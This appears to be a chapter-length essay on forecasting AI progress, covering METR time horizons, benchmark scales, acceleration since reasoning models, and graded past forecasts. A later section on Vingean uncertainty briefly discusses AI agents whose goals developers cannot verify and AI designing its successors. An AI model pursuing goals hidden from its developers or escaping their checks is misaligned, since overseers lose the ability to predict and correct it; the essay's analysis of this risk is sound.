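The best candidate for a jump came a few months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12.

That is a 2.4-fold increase, or 1.26 doublings (log₂ 2.4). At seven months per doubling, it equals 8.8 months of progress. Only 2.5 months had passed, so the discontinuity is about 6 months. At four months per doubling, the increase equals 5.1 months of progress and the discontinuity is 2.6 months. A forecaster who had already noticed the faster trend would have expected a model this capable less than three months after it actually appeared.

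The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how much the answer depends on where the true value falls in that range. It also includes METR's estimate of 7 hours and 11 minutes, which leaves out the tasks METR had made public.

| Opus 4.6's horizon | Progress at 7 months per doubling | Progress at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
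| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 3.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 12 hours (main estimate) | 8.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 26 months | 15 months |

So the data are compatible with both almost no progress and two years' worth of progress in those 2.5 months. On private tasks alone, the new model falls slightly behind the four-month trend.

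The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of METR's tasks. Of 19 software tasks that should take a person more than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, according to Cotra. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The figure is also fragile. According to METR's note on modelling, if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better. This is because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its midpoint toward longer tasks.

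The difference between 7 and 12 hours comes mainly from a few machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, a public set. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 always did. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to have been especially good at making programs run better, which helps on these tasks. Success on particular tasks can therefore jump between two releases while the average over hundreds of tasks rises by the amount expected from a few months of progress at the trend rate. All-or-nothing scoring could also explain part of such a jump.

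None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At seven months per doubling, a ten-year discontinuity between the two models would have needed 17.5 doublings, taking the horizon from 5 hours to about 460 years of full-time work. Cotra doubts that many tasks are even a year long, since people can usually divide a project of that size into shorter pieces. The threshold suits measures that improve slowly, such as the size of ships. In a field where horizons grow eightfold a year, a result that comes six months early may matter a great deal, so reporting how many months early a result came is more informative than reporting whether it passes the threshold.

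### A common scale for many tests

METR's measure covers mostly software, and many other benchmarks have too short a useful life to show a trend. Models all fail a hard test at first and all pass it a year or two later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ( α · (C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

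Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability approaches difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Since the scale has no natural zero, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, to 0.

The fit puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.1 and α = 4, they would score 12% and 90%. With D = 0 and the same α, both would score above 99%, too close to tell the models apart. But if enough models are tested on both benchmarks, researchers can use the scores to work out how much harder one is than the other, and then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

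The procedure doesn't use release dates, yet the best models' capability rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale also agrees fairly well with METR's. When Ho and colleagues converted one into the other, a yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponded to multiplying the time horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubling it about every four months.

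Ho and colleagues then tested how well a line drawn through the models available at the start of September 2024 would have predicted later progress. The line slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. They chose this date because it was about the worst possible one for a forecaster, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model. A major change in training method therefore caused only a modest error in a one-year forecast of general capability. This is only one test, though, and like a forecast of loss, it does not show which particular abilities models will have.

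A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### A step, a steeper slope, or both

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line whose slope could change once. The slope rose in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

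Later work supports the finding. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, reported in an update that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the two years after April 2024 as over the two years before, and that METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by fitting each curve to early models and checking how well it predicted models of the next six months. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described the data best. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

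On this account, progress both jumped and sped up. Scores published by Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the jump. They put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 1.81 and o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, at 2.16. That gain of 0.35 units took about three months, but would have taken a year at the rate before April 2024. The jump was therefore equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, or about three months at the faster rate that followed. A jump would also help explain why the estimated bend in the trend falls in April, several months before the first reasoning model. A method that allows a line to bend but not to break may fit a sudden jump by starting the steeper part too early.

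Epoch's researchers caution that several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Their fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning, so the speed-up may be much smaller elsewhere.

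In data from late 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The commentator dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and preferred to read them as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Either reading is hard to rule out with so few models on the graph. The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead over the old trend, while a jump adds to it only once.

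### Is an hour always the same distance?

Whether AI progress appears to jump depends on the scale used to measure it. Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart, objects that AI capability has no true unit. Time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours rise in equal steps if we count doublings and in growing steps if we count hours, and both scales rank the models in the same order. Stretching one part of the scale could also make an ordinary improvement there look like a jump.

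Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something like this in METR's own data. They used the results of 26 AI systems on all 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty generally rose steadily with human time, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. A system that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore do most of the 30-minute ones, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

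GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in the flat stretch, where longer tasks are little harder than shorter ones. Some of the rapid growth after its release may therefore reflect the tasks more than the models. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain other flat or steep stretches. An ordinary improvement would look like a jump if the stretch between, say, 20 and 100 hours were flat, and steady progress would look like a stall if it were steep.

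The overall trend holds despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential. They also plotted their statistical model's estimate of each system's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's. Human time also has a practical meaning that an abstract score lacks, since employers want to know how much work they can hand over. That makes it a reasonable scale for usefulness, even if equal distances on it don't correspond to equal improvements in the models.

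### How firm is the doubling time?

Estimates of how long tasks take people are imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

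If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which nobody can check with the public data. Those people would have finished faster, making long tasks look too short and recent progress look too slow. METR describes an error with the opposite effect, since the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many overestimates.

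Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR re-estimated the same models after moving from its first task set to *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. Over the 21 months between the two models, that means a doubling every 5.2 months on the old tasks or every 3.6 months on the new ones.

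*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, examined this switch. Across seven models measured on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A graph that joins old and new figures will therefore show some acceleration that comes from the change of test. METR avoided this by comparing growth since 2023 on each set of tasks, and found a doubling time of 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new. Both are shorter than seven months, so the change of tasks can't account for the whole speed-up.

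Costa also found that 52 of the quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's programme. These results are not independent, because they share tasks, scoring and methods, so an error in one is likely to affect the others. Of 62 AI systems, only 7 had both a published estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. That is too little data to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods, which forecasters would need to do if either started to slow. Epoch's index also shows the 2024 speed-up, which is valuable evidence because the index draws on a much wider range of tests, though both measures test many of the same models.

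### Shorter horizons in real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that screenshots of the METR chart circulate widely, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are like new hires who don't know the project. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the same contrast in METR's November update, with models weaker at judgement than at coding.

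*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index and METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate was about 12 minutes.

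Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Two months later, METR's own measurements put the best public models' time horizons at up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. Horizons at an 80% success rate are much shorter, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one. If that ratio still held, the best models' 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours, which is about 13 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 times.

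Naam also lists readers' objections, including that some real tasks may be impossible. This would greatly affect 80% horizons. In the earlier example, the model with a 4-hour horizon had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, perhaps because someone left out necessary information, the model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. By the same formula, its 80% horizon would fall to about one minute. If 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80% on tasks of any length. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be well ahead of both companies.

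A shorter horizon on messy work does not by itself contradict the trend, because the horizon could be fifty times shorter and still grow just as fast. METR found similar exponential growth in several other kinds of work, with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations is more damaging. If that continues, the speed-up since 2024 will prove largely confined to tasks that a program can score, but four months of figures from one company are not enough to establish this.

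## How well have people forecast AI progress?

Trend lines have predicted the average scores of new systems fairly well, but anyone can redraw a trend line once the results are in. A forecast published in advance, with a number and a date, is a stricter test. Many of these forecasts can now be checked, and they missed, some by predicting too much progress and others by predicting too little.

### Two early contests

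In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. On the MMLU exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

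A deadline can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. Google published the 50.3% result in the last days of June. If it had published a week later, the 12.7% forecast would have looked much better, but the forecasters would have been just as wrong about how soon such a model would exist.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%.

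We can score these probabilities the same way developers score a language model, by measuring the surprise, in bits, at what happened. The superforecasters' surprise at the gold medal was 5.4 bits, and the experts' was 3.5. In a public argument about the same question in early 2022, Christiano gave a chance of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, so Yudkowsky's surprise was at most 2.6 bits. We can't conclude from one event that any of them was badly calibrated, since an event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But forecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks by a wide margin. All three results depended on the same improvement in language models, so the misses are not independent and may amount to one large mistake that several groups shared.

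### Bold forecasts for 2025

*2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection that also grades earlier predictions, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The collection marks this as false for September of that year. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by December, but the best score was 37.2%. But the sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list.

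According to the collection, people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect the most progress. So the failure of bold forecasts for 2025 doesn't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic.

A survey reduces this problem because everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that AI Digest ran to track whether AI was starting to automate its own development. Cotra, who took the survey in December 2024, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after Cotra answered, the best score on it rose from about 2% to about 24%. Cotra expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. AI Digest's survey for 2026 cannot be graded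 until the year ends.

The most detailed forecast from this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, developments the scenario expected within 12 months would take about 18. One of the larger misses was the prediction that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025.

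The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75% as more data came in. Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, calculating that its time horizons at 80% reliability were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. The objection that some real tasks are impossible also applies to this comparison.

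Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period, the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in 6 to 18 months.

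Some other gradings only count how many predictions came true. The State of AI Report, an annual industry survey, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, four still undecided, and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade. Such counts are hard to interpret because the forecasters did not give a probability for each prediction. A 48% hit rate, like the State of AI Report's, would be excellent for predictions that seemed unlikely when they were made, but poor for ones that seemed nearly certain.

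### Will the time horizon reach 24 hours?

The reasoning behind Cotra's forecasts for 2026, the revision and most of the result are public. On 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had reported, 4 hours and 49 minutes. Extending the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this a little because progress might have sped up, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon METR would report by then, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

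Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, which left about 13 months for the horizon to grow, so each forecast implies a doubling time.

| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| 15 hours (20th percentile in January) | 7.9 months |
| 24 hours (median in January) | 5.6 months |
| 40 hours (80th percentile in January) | 4.3 months |
| 100 hours (the March revision) | 3.0 months |

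The January forecast covered doubling times from slightly longer than METR's original seven months to about four months, the recent trend. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on the kind of software tasks METR had been using would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

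In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer tasks. Taken at face value, this result makes the January forecast look very good and the March forecast look nearly four times too high. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR most recently estimated, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is still within the January range.

This verdict is less clear because METR changed its tasks. According to Newsroom America, the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Cotra's January forecast was about whatever number METR would report, and Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. The March guess, however, was about tasks like the old ones, and results on those can't settle the verdict because METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours on them are unreliable.

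A rough calculation suggests that an hour on the new tasks may correspond to more than an hour on the old ones. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.5, it would have grown tenfold in a year, from 4.8 hours to about 49. METR measured at most 27. Either the best models improved more slowly than that during the year, or Opus 4.5 would have scored only about 2.7 hours on the new tasks. In the second case, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to about 49 on the old ones. That is about twice Cotra's January median and half of 100 hours, so both forecasts would be off by a factor of about two.

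The January forecast still deserves more credit because it gave a range and METR has published a number inside it. But the forecast may have been accurate partly because of how METR happened to build the new tasks.

METR's staff did similarly well. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest reported horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, they gave on average a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. These answers imply a median of a little over 20 hours, far above the seven-month trend. The horizon has since passed 16 hours but, as of November, not 32, so in each case the outcome so far is the one they considered more likely. Only ten or twelve people answered each question, and their forecasts assumed that METR would still report something comparable. They gave only about a 60% chance of a clear answer.

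Two forecasts of "the time horizon" can also differ enormously and both be right, because they can refer to different tasks or reliability levels. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, horizons would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but hours or days at 90%, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

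### The acceleration that forecasters did not expect

In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps 8-hour horizons by the time of writing, but actual progress was slower. Forecasts for 2026 were too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR later estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about two times.

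The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

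METR's estimate for Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By the time of the update, the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

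In the scenario, benchmark scores rose faster than they have in reality, and AI began to speed up AI research later than it actually did. Its writers had expected the two to move together. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also found that METR's report pointed to earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

We can't yet tell whether the new dates are better than the old ones. The report covers one company, its estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners would emerge by early 2027. Redwood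 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

### Predicting a famous proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, guiding the approach for much of the way. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

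A famous result can make astonished headlines even if forecasters expected it, so only predictions made before the proof show how well people forecast it. *2025 in AI predictions* records several. In the closest match, Aidan McLau in 2024 gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The first such proof came almost 11 months after the end of 2025, from a different company's model.

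Several other forecasts were too slow. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That year two people bet $1,000 on whether AI would have produced any interesting mathematics by the end of 2030, with the mathematician Daniel Litt as judge. The odds were even, so betting against AI made sense only for someone who thought it would probably produce no interesting mathematics by then.

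Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, made a more demanding bet with Litt. Besiroglu wins if, within five years, AI can write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* for at most $100,000 each. The odds were three to one in Besiroglu's favour. If that means he stood to win three times what he risked, Litt's side made sense only for someone who put the chance of AI succeeding below 25%. One proof does not decide this bet, because AI must be able to do such work repeatedly and within the cost limit.

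In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted that, through the end of 2027, AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" and that people would broadly accept that language models were reaching a plateau. Lunt based these predictions on a distinction between shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. Lunt argued that language models are bad at deep thinking because they pass information through a limited number of layers and then commit to a token, which makes it hard to explore many paths and give up the bad ones.

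The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the first prediction, which still has a year to go. Lunt could reply that Alpöge supplied the deep thinking, and we cannot tell from the proof alone how much of the crucial insight came from Alpöge and how much from the AI. The same uncertainty affects one of Cotra's January forecasts. She was about 80% confident that in 2026 AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue would publish. The proof is important enough for such a venue, but it may not count as written from scratch because a mathematician guided the work.

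Some forecasts about mathematics have not yet been tested. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that a system able to invent a new Riemann hypothesis was probably three to five years away. An AI's proof of an old conjecture is not evidence that AI can pose one of similar value.

These forecasts are individual statements, so we can't infer from them what a typical mathematician or AI researcher expected. They do show that informed opinion varied widely. In forecasts made within about a year of each other, one person thought a Millennium Prize problem would probably be solved in 2025, and another accepted even odds that AI would do nothing of interest to mathematicians by 2030.

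### Wrong level, wrong date or too much confidence?

Some forecasts were wrong partly because they started from wrong estimates of the present. Cotra's revenue forecast for 2025 multiplied a figure of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024 by about 3.8. Another estimate put the starting figure at $6.4 billion, which would have raised the forecast to $24 billion and removed about half of the error. *AI 2027* started with too high an estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. In a comment on its grading, the AI Futures Project explained that a METR study with much less favorable results had not yet come out. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level the team had assumed for the start of the year, so the grading understates how much it grew.

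Better data on existing systems would reduce mistakes of this kind. Errors in timing are harder to avoid, and the same forecaster can predict some developments too early and others too late, as Greenblatt did in 2025 and 2026. Adding a year to every prediction, for example, would have improved McLau's forecast but made the Olympiad forecasts worse.

The most widespread fault seems to be overconfidence. In late 2024 Carlini (2025), a researcher in machine-learning security, asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many questions asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain it. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. Respondents could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right,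 but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half must be wrong, whatever the result.

Carlini found the same pattern on every question, both among those who expected AI to transform everything and among those who expected it to fizzle out. The respondents were readers who chose to take part, and many may never have given a 90% range before. But teams that forecast AI for a living have also been wrong. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project, which reported more confidence in August 2026 and then moved its dates sharply in November.

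Forecasters can also catch their errors earlier by predicting quantities that people can check along the way. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, called LEAP. The panel's forecast, quoted in the collection of 2025 predictions, is that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of US working hours, up from 2%, and use 7% of the country's electricity, up from 1%. If growth is steady over five years, the share of hours assisted by AI should rise by about 55% a year and AI's share of electricity by about 48%, so the panel could detect a large error before 2030.

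Small disagreements about the speed of progress justify wide ranges for dates. From 27 hours in November 2026, the best models' time horizon would have to double 6.2 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That would take until the autumn of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until the middle of 2030 at the original seven months. A forecaster who can't rule out either pace should give a range of at least 21 months, before allowing for a further speed-up, a slowdown or another change of tasks.

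## Does forecasting get harder once systems pass human level?

Most of the forecasts we can check so far were about systems that were still catching up with skilled people. The argument's sixth premise is that forecasters will do worse once systems overtake people. They may be unable to foresee what a smarter system will choose to do, and they may run out of ways to measure it. A system good at AI research could also change the speed of the progress they are extrapolating. None of these difficulties depends on next-token prediction, since they would arise just as much with a system that had learned everything by trial and error. The clearest examples come from board games.

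### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Vingean uncertainty is the inability to foresee a stronger player's moves. Yudkowsky named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write characters more intelligent than himself. According to Arbital, as the player gets stronger, an onlooker becomes less sure of the moves but more sure of the result.

Chess ratings show how predictable the result is. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

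E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a lead of 400 points, E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, it is 0.99. Longer contests are safer still. If we ignore draws, a player with a 400-point lead has about a 99% chance of winning at least four games out of six.

The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict than the result. If an onlooker typically gives the actual move a probability of one quarter, the surprise is 2 bits per move, or 80 bits over a game of 40 moves. If the player has a 400-point rating lead and draws are ruled out, the average surprise at the result is only 0.44 bits.

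The result is so predictable because everyone knows the player's goal and the rules confine play to the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a top chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do in the game, but knows it won't upset the board. No comparable rules confine an AI agent with internet access. Its developers may also be unsure of its goal, since training rewards behaviour without settling what goal the system learns. If they don't know its goal, their confidence that it will succeed tells them little about what will happen.

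Developers would face the same difficulty if they let an AI design its successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, whoever approves the design has to do so without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A reader of that page asks whether someone could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but that would amount to running the program. Developers do something similar when they test a finished model. They can give it a thousand problems and count how many it solves, even if they couldn't have predicted any of its answers.

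Vingean uncertainty therefore supports the claim that nobody can predict a more capable system's particular answers or moves, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody can predict which abilities a larger model will have.

### Chess took decades and Go took months

The Elo formula predicts a match only if both ratings are known. Forecasting the rating of a program that doesn't exist yet is a separate problem, and it would have been much easier in chess than in Go.

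Chess programs could beat club players in the 1960s. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the deciding match 4.5 to 1.5. A program first reached a master's rating, about 2200, in 1981. Others beat grandmasters in 1988. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800, so the programs took 16 years to gain roughly 600 points.

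In Go, the best programs of the early 2010s still needed a head start of about four stones against professionals. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Lee had expected to win easily. By DeepMind's own ratings, the version that beat Lee was about 600 points stronger than the one that beat Fan. Chess programs took 16 years to make about the same gain, though ratings from different games are only roughly comparable.

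Human level was not a special point in either game. AlphaGo was already improving very fast when it was weaker than Lee, and it gained more than 1,000 points in the ten months after their match. Go differed from chess mainly because DeepMind had a new method and far more computing power than earlier teams. A forecaster who extended the trend in Go programs up to 2014 would have been wrong while AlphaGo was still weaker than the best professionals.

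### Running out of people to compare with

To measure time horizons, METR needs people to complete its tasks while being timed, and tasks hard enough that the models sometimes fail. Both are running short. ErnestScribbler points out that there were some tasks that nobody METR hired managed to finish. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that were hard for the latest models.

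A model that solves every task in a test could be slightly or far better than the test requires. Suppose it solves all 20 of a benchmark's 8-hour tasks. Its true success rate on such tasks might be 99%, but a model with a true rate of 86% would also solve all 20 about one time in twenty. Under METR's formula with β = 1, a 99% rate implies a time horizon of 792 hours, while an 86% rate implies about 49 hours.

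METR has since added harder tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues found in November that on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human scores are no longer the highest.

Comparisons with people who don't use AI are disappearing too. METR had been running a controlled trial in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* reports that the results became unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to take part, the trial will underestimate how much AI speeds developers up.

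Work that only an expert can judge is even harder to measure. Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving on these tasks. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Two verbal ratings a year apart are too few to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

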